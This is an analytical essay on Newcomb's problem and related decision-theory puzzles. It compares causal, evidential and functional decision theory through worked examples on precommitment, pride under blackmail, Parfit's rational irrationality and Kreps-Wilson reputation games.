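Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, think that the story fails to specify which of two games the agent is playing. Any joint probability of a choice and a forecast can be split up in two ways:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

In one game, the predictor sets how well its forecasts match the agent's choices, and the agent sets only how likely it is to make each choice, so the agent should take one box. In the other, the predictor sets how likely each forecast is, and the agent chooses independently of the forecast, so the agent should take both boxes.

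Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. For example, if the agent takes both boxes three quarters of the time whatever the forecast, the predictor can't always be right. Similar conflicts arise for nearly any level of accuracy above one half, so they call the usual assumption of perfect prediction a red herring. They also say that their solution doesn't depend on disputed ideas like free will or causation.

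Their proof clarifies what each side holds fixed, but I don't think it removes the disagreement. Two-boxers can accept from the predictor's record that P(forecast | choice) is high, but they deny that this number should guide a choice made after the forecast. Most of the literature also treats these probabilities as the agent's credences about a prediction already made, not as moves that either player chooses in a game. An agent can therefore be confident that the forecast matches its choice without supposing that it is playing the game in which one-boxing is best.

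### Winning with accurate beliefs

Defenders of one-boxing often point to how much money one-boxers make, but this argument requires a real predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares build that requirement into their main claim, which is that FDT seems to do better than its two rivals whenever the agent has accurate beliefs and nothing except its behaviour in the dilemma affects the outcome. They call such dilemmas fair.

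The condition limits what they claim about FDT's results, but it doesn't change FDT's advice. An FDT agent that falsely believes in a predictor that models its reasoning will still take one box and get nothing, because the box is empty, while a CDT agent gets $1,000. An agent with reasonable beliefs can also lose. The victim of bribed witnesses believes what the evidence supports and loses the same $1,000 as the dreamer.

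*On Functional Decision Theory* quotes the condition about accurate beliefs with two question marks after it, and disputes that FDT is superior even where that condition holds. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have children, which would make their life miserable. They have reason to believe their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and people who follow it have much worse lives than people who follow CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the case unfair because the outcome also depends on the father's behaviour, but Schwarz thinks there is no independent test of fairness by which FDT always does best.

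Yudkowsky and Soares argue in turn that a CDT agent can have accurate beliefs and choose as if they were false. In Death in Damascus, a man meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. Death predicts perfectly where the man will be and will go there. The man can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. He knows he will die in either city. But CDT evaluates each option as if Death's location didn't depend on his choice, so whichever city he expects to be in, the other looks safer.

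Now someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide where he goes, he has a 50% chance of surviving. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent refuses, because it already values its best option as though it had at least an even chance of survival. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists wouldn't accept that CDT gets such cases wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, correcting an agent's beliefs isn't enough to protect it, because an agent following CDT may not use those beliefs when it chooses.

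### Who pays for a false belief?

Unlike an agent that has bound itself, an agent that acts on its present beliefs can stop acting on them when it finds out that they are false. The following example is original to this report. Every day, a host offers an agent the usual two boxes and claims that a 99% accurate predictor has made a new prediction. There is no predictor, and the closed box is always empty. The agent starts with a credence of 0.99 that the host's claim is true and 0.01 that the closed box is always empty.

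If the claim were true, someone who takes one box would find it empty only 1% of the time. Each empty box therefore divides the odds in favour of the predictor by 100. If c is the agent's credence in the predictor, EDT favours one box as long as

c × $980,000 > $1,000

which means that c must be above about 0.001.

| Round | Credence in the predictor | Expected advantage of one box | Choice under EDT |
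|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | $969,200 | One box |
| 2 | 0.497 | $486,500 | One box |
| 3 | 0.0098 | $8,600 | One box |
| 4 | 0.0001 | −$900 | Both boxes |

The agent gives up $3,000 in all and then takes both boxes. An agent that bound itself to taking one box because of the same false belief gives up $1,000 every round. After a hundred rounds it has lost $100,000, even though it stopped believing in the predictor during the first week.

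A CDT agent takes both boxes from the start and loses nothing, but because it never one-boxes, it hardly learns whether the predictor is real. A real predictor would also leave the box empty for a two-boxer 99% of the time, so an empty box is barely evidence against the host's claim. After a hundred rounds, the agent still has a credence of about 97% in that false claim.

The EDT agent loses little because it is willing to learn. Even if it had started with a credence of only one in a trillion that the box was always empty, it would have stopped after eight rounds. But if it had been completely certain of the predictor, or had explained away each empty box as a test of its faith, it would never have stopped. If the host plays only one round, as in the standard problem, the agent has no chance to learn and loses the same $1,000 as the agent that bound itself.

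The agent could bind itself less rigidly, committing to one box unless the first three closed boxes are all empty. A genuine predictor would leave a committed one-boxer with three empty boxes only once in a million times, so the agent would lose little by including the exception. An updateless agent with the same starting credences would also stop one-boxing after three empty boxes, since the policy that looks best at the outset already allows for such a run.

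Binding can also protect an agent from beliefs it acquires later. Suppose someone has sensible views about predictors on Monday but knows that a persuasive swindler is coming on Tuesday. The swindler will convince them that the closed box holds $1 million if they take it alone, then pocket the $1,000 they leave behind. If they bind themselves on Monday to taking both boxes, they will keep the $1,000 even if they believe the swindler on Tuesday.

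This protection would be expensive if the visitor turned out to be honest. Let f be the agent's credence on Monday that the visitor is a fraud. If the visitor really has a 99% accurate predictor, and it hasn't made its forecast yet, being bound to both boxes costs $979,000 on average. The binding is worthwhile only if

f × $1,000 > (1 − f) × $979,000

which requires f to be above 99.9%. Real claims of this kind may well be fraudulent that often. But a swindler can promise a larger prize at no extra cost, and a promised billion raises the required credence to about 99.9999%. Committing early is safer when the agent's judgement is likely to get worse, and acting on present beliefs is safer when the agent is likely to learn something.

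### Cold water and good hearts

Experiments suggest that many people act on a belief of this sort without any earlier commitment. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested how long 38 undergraduates could bear to hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the procedure. After the first test, participants heard that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type means a shorter and less healthy life. Some heard that a bad heart makes people tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. They all then rode an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the test.

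Most participants' tolerance for cold water shifted in the direction that would indicate a good heart, although keeping an arm in the water can't change which type of heart someone has. According to the Stanford University News Service, most denied trying to influence the result, and the few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis. The story about hearts was made up, but the participants heard it from experimenters at a medical facility, so their belief, though false, was reasonably well founded.

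This looks like the reasoning of the man in Nozick's disease case, who chose baseball as a sign of good genes. EDT might not recommend it, though. Someone who knows that they kept their arm in the water only to get a good result has learned little about their heart, which is the tickle defence again. Amos Tversky similarly said that people have to deny to themselves that they tried for a good result before they can infer that they are healthy.

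The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that no part of the mind has to deceive another here. Wanting a healthy heart could lead people both to hold out longer and to believe that they weren't doing so on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this attributes too much to motivation, because whatever shifts people's tolerance has to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they need to last.

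Their own model adds the value of good news to the ordinary value of an outcome:

total utility = u(x, θ) + λ × Σ v(θ) × p(θ | x)

Here x is the time spent in the water, θ is the person's hidden sensitivity to cold, and u is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is. The sum adds up v, the relief or anxiety of discovering each possible θ, weighted by how probable that θ seems after x seconds. The number λ is how much weight the person gives to such news. On this model people may want to feel reassured, and holding out longer can cause that feeling. The experiment can't easily distinguish them from people who choose an act because it is evidence of good health.

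Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also ran their own experiment, though not a direct replication, in which participants repeatedly assessed their performance in a competitive categorisation task. These assessments couldn't improve their performance, but they could affect how likely the participants thought they were to win. Financial incentives changed how much people deceived themselves, and confidence was highest at moderate levels of self-deception.

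### Signs of salvation

Jeffrey called Newcomb's problem a secular, science-fictional successor to the problems of predestination. Philosophers often illustrate those problems with the Calvinists whom the sociologist Max Weber described. These Calvinists believed that God had already chosen who would be saved, so good works couldn't earn salvation, but they still found good works essential as a *sign* that they were among the chosen. According to the Stanford University News Service, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that acting to provide evidence of one's salvation is a separate form of rationality from acting for the sake of effects, and he doesn't regard it as self-deception.

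Quattrone and Tversky argued in 1985 that Calvinists may have even more motive to behave well than Catholics, for whom good and bad deeds add up and confession is available. For a Calvinist, one sinful deed can be enough to show that they are not among the chosen. Suppose the chosen always do good and everyone else does good 90% of the time. For someone who starts with an even chance of salvation, one good deed raises that chance only to about 53%, but one bad deed lowers it to zero.

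No Calvinist could have precommitted, because God had chosen whom to save before they were born. If their conduct was rational, it must have been rational because of what they believed when they acted. Under EDT, those beliefs could make good works rational even if the beliefs were false or unfounded, though a Calvinist who did good *only* to produce the sign of salvation would face the same difficulty as the participants who admitted trying. Under CDT, predestination gives no reason for good works, but Calvinists could still have valued them for other reasons.

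### What people choose

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Tversky tested Newcomb's problem with a fictitious computer program as the predictor. They described the program as making its predictions from an existing database, to discourage participants from imagining backward causation. Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) took one box and 14 (35%) took both. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

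Shafir and Tversky think there are no grounds for one-boxing without backward causation, and they explain the result as quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as though they could influence an outcome. They link this to a broader failure to think through each possibility separately. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, people cooperated more often when they didn't know what the other player had done than when they knew. But this explanation assumes that CDT is correct. A participant who trusted the program and reasoned by EDT would also have taken one box, without magical thinking.

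Larger polls show no consensus. *Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson, 2025) collects results from a *Guardian* poll with 31,854 votes and two PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* breaks down the earlier PhilPapers survey by group.

| Group | One box | Both boxes | Other answers | One-boxers among those who picked a side |
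|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | 53.5% | 46.5% | None | 53.5% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% | 40% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% | 30% |
| Professional philosophers, 2020 | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.2% | 44% |

Two-boxing is more common among specialists, although only 31 were counted. They may have learned better arguments, or the field may attract and keep people who already find CDT convincing. Newcomb was a one-boxer. Wolpert and Benford, one of whom worked with him, report that he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

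In the 2009 survey, most theists with an opinion chose one box, while atheists leaned towards both. This is weak evidence that people who already believe in an all-knowing being find the predictor easier to accept, because the correlation was only 0.125 and someone can accept the predictor completely and still take both boxes. The surveys recorded which choice philosophers favoured, not how far they could believe the story, so they don't show how many one-boxers were acting on a doubt like the one Ninan describes.

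## Can an odd belief or desire take the place of a commitment?

An agent that never bound itself may still take one box because of something it wants or believes. Suppose a CDT agent would feel greedy taking both boxes and would pay $1,001 to avoid that feeling. It takes one box whatever it thinks the closed box holds. A superstitious CDT agent, which wrongly gives some credence to the idea that its choice controls what is in the box, does the same if that credence is above 0.1%. If they had these quirks when a 99% accurate predictor examined them, either agent wins $990,000 on average, the same as if it had bound itself to take one box. A CDT agent with neither quirk wins $11,000 on average.

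### Too proud to pay

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that a change of desires can often achieve what FDT was designed to achieve. In his main example, Donald has committed an indiscretion. Stormy has found out and can demand hush money. If Donald refuses, he exposes her as a blackmailer and his indiscretion becomes public, which hurts them both. Stormy is extremely good at predicting his reaction, but not infallible. Donald is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else.

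Suppose that Stormy would demand $10,000, that exposure would cost Donald $100,000, and that her forecasts are right 99% of the time. She threatens him only if she predicts that he will pay. His expected losses are:

Would pay: 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900

Would refuse: 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000

Once the threat has arrived, CDT and EDT both favour paying, because losing $10,000 is better than losing $100,000, and Stormy can foresee this. But Donald refuses if he has bound himself to refuse, or if he follows FDT, which compares the two policies. He also refuses if he follows CDT and is so proud that giving in to Stormy would feel as bad to him as losing more than $90,000, because refusing then has better consequences by his own standards.

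| Donald | Response to a threat | Average loss | Step needed before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT, without pride | Pays | $9,900 | None |
| Has bound himself to refuse | Refuses | $1,000 | Binding himself |
| Follows FDT | Refuses | $1,000 | None |
| Follows CDT, too proud to pay | Refuses | $1,000 | None, if he is already proud |

The last three men nearly always avoid the threat, and only one of them had to commit himself. Pride protects a man only if he already has it when Stormy makes her forecast. If Donald became proud only on reading her demand, he would lose $90,000 more than if he had paid.

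Schwarz proposes a similar remedy for the dilemma between twins. In his version, two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one of them cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, the two serve two years in total if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse and may be much better, so CDT favours it unless she is certain that her twin will confess.

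A defender of FDT can object that this changes the problem, since a proud Donald has different payoffs from the original Donald. That is true, but Schwarz is asking what sort of agent would do well in a world like ours. He would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Situations like blackmail were probably common in our evolutionary history, and he thinks evolution could have dealt with them by changing what people want. In a comment on his post about binding, Schwarz adds that real people also care about punishing those who make unfair offers. People who know that someone would rather get nothing than accept $1 out of $100 will seldom make that person such an offer.

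Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doesn't mind, because such problems practically never arise. If they did, a mild distaste for greed would be enough to change the agent's choice.

One advantage of FDT over pride is that its advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. With these stakes, refusing is the better policy only if Stormy's accuracy exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If she is right only 80% of the time, a policy of paying costs $8,000 on average and a policy of refusing costs $20,000, so an FDT agent would pay, while a proud one would still refuse. Accuracy also matters for Schwarz's complaint that FDT would have someone accept ruin to save $1. If ruin costs $100,000, FDT recommends this only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

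### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

A proud man can still think clearly, but in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes someone who escapes a threat by giving up clear thinking altogether. A robber breaks into his house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. If he hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could give the police his license plate number. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he is serious.

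The man remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling, and he drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, saying, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, the man says that it is agony and asks him to continue. No threat can now make the man open the safe, and he is in no state to write down a licence plate number, so the robber's best option is to flee.

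Parfit thinks that, on any plausible theory, it is rational for the man to take the drug, although his behaviour afterwards is very irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". The case is a counterexample to the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to give oneself that motive and irrational to get rid of it.

Gauthier, who held that it is rational to act on a disposition that is rational to have, replied that the man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit changes the story to rule this out. The robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. His mental state protects him, so the burning achieves nothing and is a regrettable side effect. Gauthier's view still implies that burning the manuscripts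 is rational, since it results from an advantageous disposition, and Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

In a second story, two people live on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. He uses the bomb to enslave the other, who regains his freedom by becoming a "threat-ignorer". Both are transparent, so neither can fake a disposition. Then the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut.

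Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational. He later held that someone should act on a disposition only if they still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. Parfit replies with a version in which ignoring threats once saved the man's life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man would soon be free if he gave up the coconut, but even under the revised rule he should refuse and die. Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must still be beneficial when the person acts. But then it would be rational to break a promise secretly once it had served its purpose. By the same rule, an agent disposed to take one box could take both, because its disposition is no longer useful once the predictor has gone.

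Whether Parfit's verdict extends to the proud Donald depends on what we count as rational. Parfit imagines a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, but she would be worse off without the desire because her work would bore her. Her overwork is still irrational under the theory that everyone should do what is best for themselves. Donald's refusal is also irrational under this theory on the rare occasion when Stormy threatens him by mistake. It isn't irrational under CDT, which takes an agent's desires as given, whether or not they are good for the agent.

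### Useful beliefs

The threat-ignorer in Parfit's story may have had to change his beliefs as well. Parfit supposes that nobody could reliably ignore threats without believing it rational to do so. Having this belief would then be in the man's interests, but that wouldn't make the belief true.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested a short argument for the same conclusion. Suppose that, according to the self-interest theory, we should believe Gauthier's theory, which is incompatible with it. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. Either way, Gauthier's theory gets no support from the self-interest theory. The argument also gives a reason not to accept FDT *only* because people who believe in it get rich.

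Beliefs adopted because they are useful are also hard to keep. Parfit imagines learning that he is fatally ill and paying a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The hypnotist would have to make him forget the visit, because Parfit couldn't go on believing that he was healthy if he remembered why he believed it. Someone who took up a superstition about the boxes to win the million would have the same problem.

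People can keep a desire more easily than a false belief once they know why they have it. Donald can know that his pride is useful, and even that he cultivated it for that reason, and still hate the thought of paying. A false belief works best for someone who acquired it without knowing it would be useful, and who therefore can't have chosen it as a substitute for binding himself.

### Crazy types

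It may be enough for others to *think* that an agent has an odd desire or belief. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell retells the story of the threat-ignorer. A reader of the piece said that people in such stories want the other player to believe they are irrational, but don't really want to be. The reader added that once the other player believes this and acts accordingly, the supposedly irrational strategy is a best response. The two players are then in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only their own strategy.

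Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain why this isn't enough. They study a game that the economist Reinhard Selten devised about a chain store and a rival that might enter its market. The following payoffs fit their conditions:

| What happens | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters and the chain gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
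| Rival enters and the chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

If the rival expects a fight, it stays out, and the chain loses nothing by planning to fight. This is a Nash equilibrium, but Kreps and Wilson find it implausible. If the rival did enter, the chain would do better to give way, so the rival has no reason to expect a fight.

Repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't help if everyone knows that the chain has these payoffs. The chain gives way in the last round, because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting in the round before would therefore achieve nothing, so the chain gives way then too, and so on back to the start. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) illustrate how odd this is with a case in which the first 100 of 1,000 rivals have all entered and been fought. By this reasoning, the next rival should still expect the chain to give way.

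The solution is to give the rivals a small doubt about whether the chain is ordinary. Game theorists call a player "crazy" if it always follows a fixed strategy that looks irrational given the ordinary payoffs. In the chain-store game, a "tough" chain enjoys fighting and always fights. Suppose an ordinary chain plays two rounds, each against a different rival, and the rivals start with a credence of 0.3 that it is tough.

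In the second round, an ordinary chain gives way. If the second rival has a credence p that the chain is tough, entering is worth

p × (−0.5) + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 − p

to it, so it enters if p is below 0.5 and stays out if p is above 0.5.

Now suppose the first rival enters. If the chain gives way, the second rival knows that it is ordinary and enters too, so the chain gets 0 in all. If the chain fights, it loses 1 now but may gain 2 by keeping the second rival out. An ordinary chain can't profit from *always* fighting, because a fight would then reveal nothing, and the second rival would enter with p still at 0.3. But if ordinary chains never fought, a single fight would convince the second rival that the chain was tough, so fighting would pay. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights with a probability f that brings the second rival's credence to exactly 0.5:

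0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × f) = 0.5

This gives f = 3/7, or about 43%. The second rival then has no preference between entering and staying out, and stays out half the time. The chain's expected payoff from fighting is therefore −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, the same as from giving way.

The first rival can work out that if it enters, it faces a fight with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Entering is therefore worth −0.1, so it stays out. In a one-round game, entering would have been worth 0.2. The ordinary chain gets 2 from the first round without fighting, because it was prepared to imitate a tough chain if the rival entered.

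With these payoffs, the first rival stays out whenever its credence that the chain is tough exceeds 1/4. Each additional round halves that threshold. With ten rounds to go, a credence of one in a thousand is enough to keep a rival out.

A similar doubt can sustain cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that one player thinks the other might be able to play only Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. If the second player is actually rational, they imitate Tit-for-Tat until near the end, because defecting would reveal that they can play other strategies and end the cooperation. However long the game is, the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit set by the payoffs and the strength of the initial doubt.

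In one variant, the second player knows that the first is rational, but the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first imitates Tit-for-Tat, hoping to deceive the second, who pretends to be deceived because both benefit. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model experimentally and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well.

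A reputation can be worth as much as a commitment. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, describes Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1989 result that, in games that allow for crazy types, a patient enough player gets the payoff it could have secured by committing to its best action at the start.

### Why one round is not enough

The ordinary chain benefits from imitation because later rivals see what it did earlier, so it stops imitating in the last round. A one-off problem has only one round, which is also the last. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses after the predictor has gone, and Donald knows that nobody will blackmail him again. Neither has a later predictor or blackmailer to influence, so CDT gives them no reason to imitate a one-boxer or a proud man.

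An ordinary Donald might still benefit from other people's pride without doing anything. Suppose Stormy can't predict individuals and knows only what proportion of people are proud, and that exposure would cost her $40,000. Threatening someone at random is worthwhile only if fewer than one person in five is proud. If a quarter of people are proud, she threatens nobody, so even men who would have paid are safe.

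A good predictor removes this protection. If Stormy's forecasts are 99% accurate and a quarter of people are proud, only about 1 in 300 of those she expects to pay will be proud, so she can safely threaten them all. Being thought proud helps Donald against someone who guesses from averages or past behaviour, but against a near-perfect predictor he has to be someone who really would refuse.

### What the substitute costs

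A commitment can apply to a single case, but a fierce desire affects the rest of a person's life. In the example with a 99% accurate blackmailer, pride saves Donald an average of $8,900. If it also leads him into quarrels that cost him $500 a year, then after eighteen years it will have cost him more than it saved. The robber's victim has less to fear because his drug soon wears off, but Parfit accepts that the victim might harm himself or his children before the police arrive.

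A false belief can affect other choices in the same way. Someone who is 1% confident that their choice controls what is in a closed box will give up $1,000 for any such box that supposedly holds more than $100,000, no matter who offers it. This costs them nothing as long as they meet only real predictors.

Rivals can also acquire odd desires that help them. Stormy doesn't threaten people who would refuse to pay, because threatening them would hurt her. If she were so spiteful that she threatened everyone and always carried out her threats, a proud Donald who refused would lose $100,000, while a humble one who paid would lose $10,000. If more than about 9% of blackmailers were like this, and the rest were like the original Stormy, people who pay would do better on average than people who refuse.

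Kreps and Wilson examine a game in which the chain and a single persistent rival are each unsure whether the other is tough. Both then have a reputation to protect, and the game becomes one of Chicken. Each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even if both were almost certain at the outset to lose money in the short run.

On Parfit's island, the result also depends on who changes first. The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer only because his master had "foolishly" not threatened to punish that change. A more careful master would have threatened to set off the bomb if the slave ever stopped responding to threats. This threat could have kept the slave from changing, because he still responded to threats at that point.
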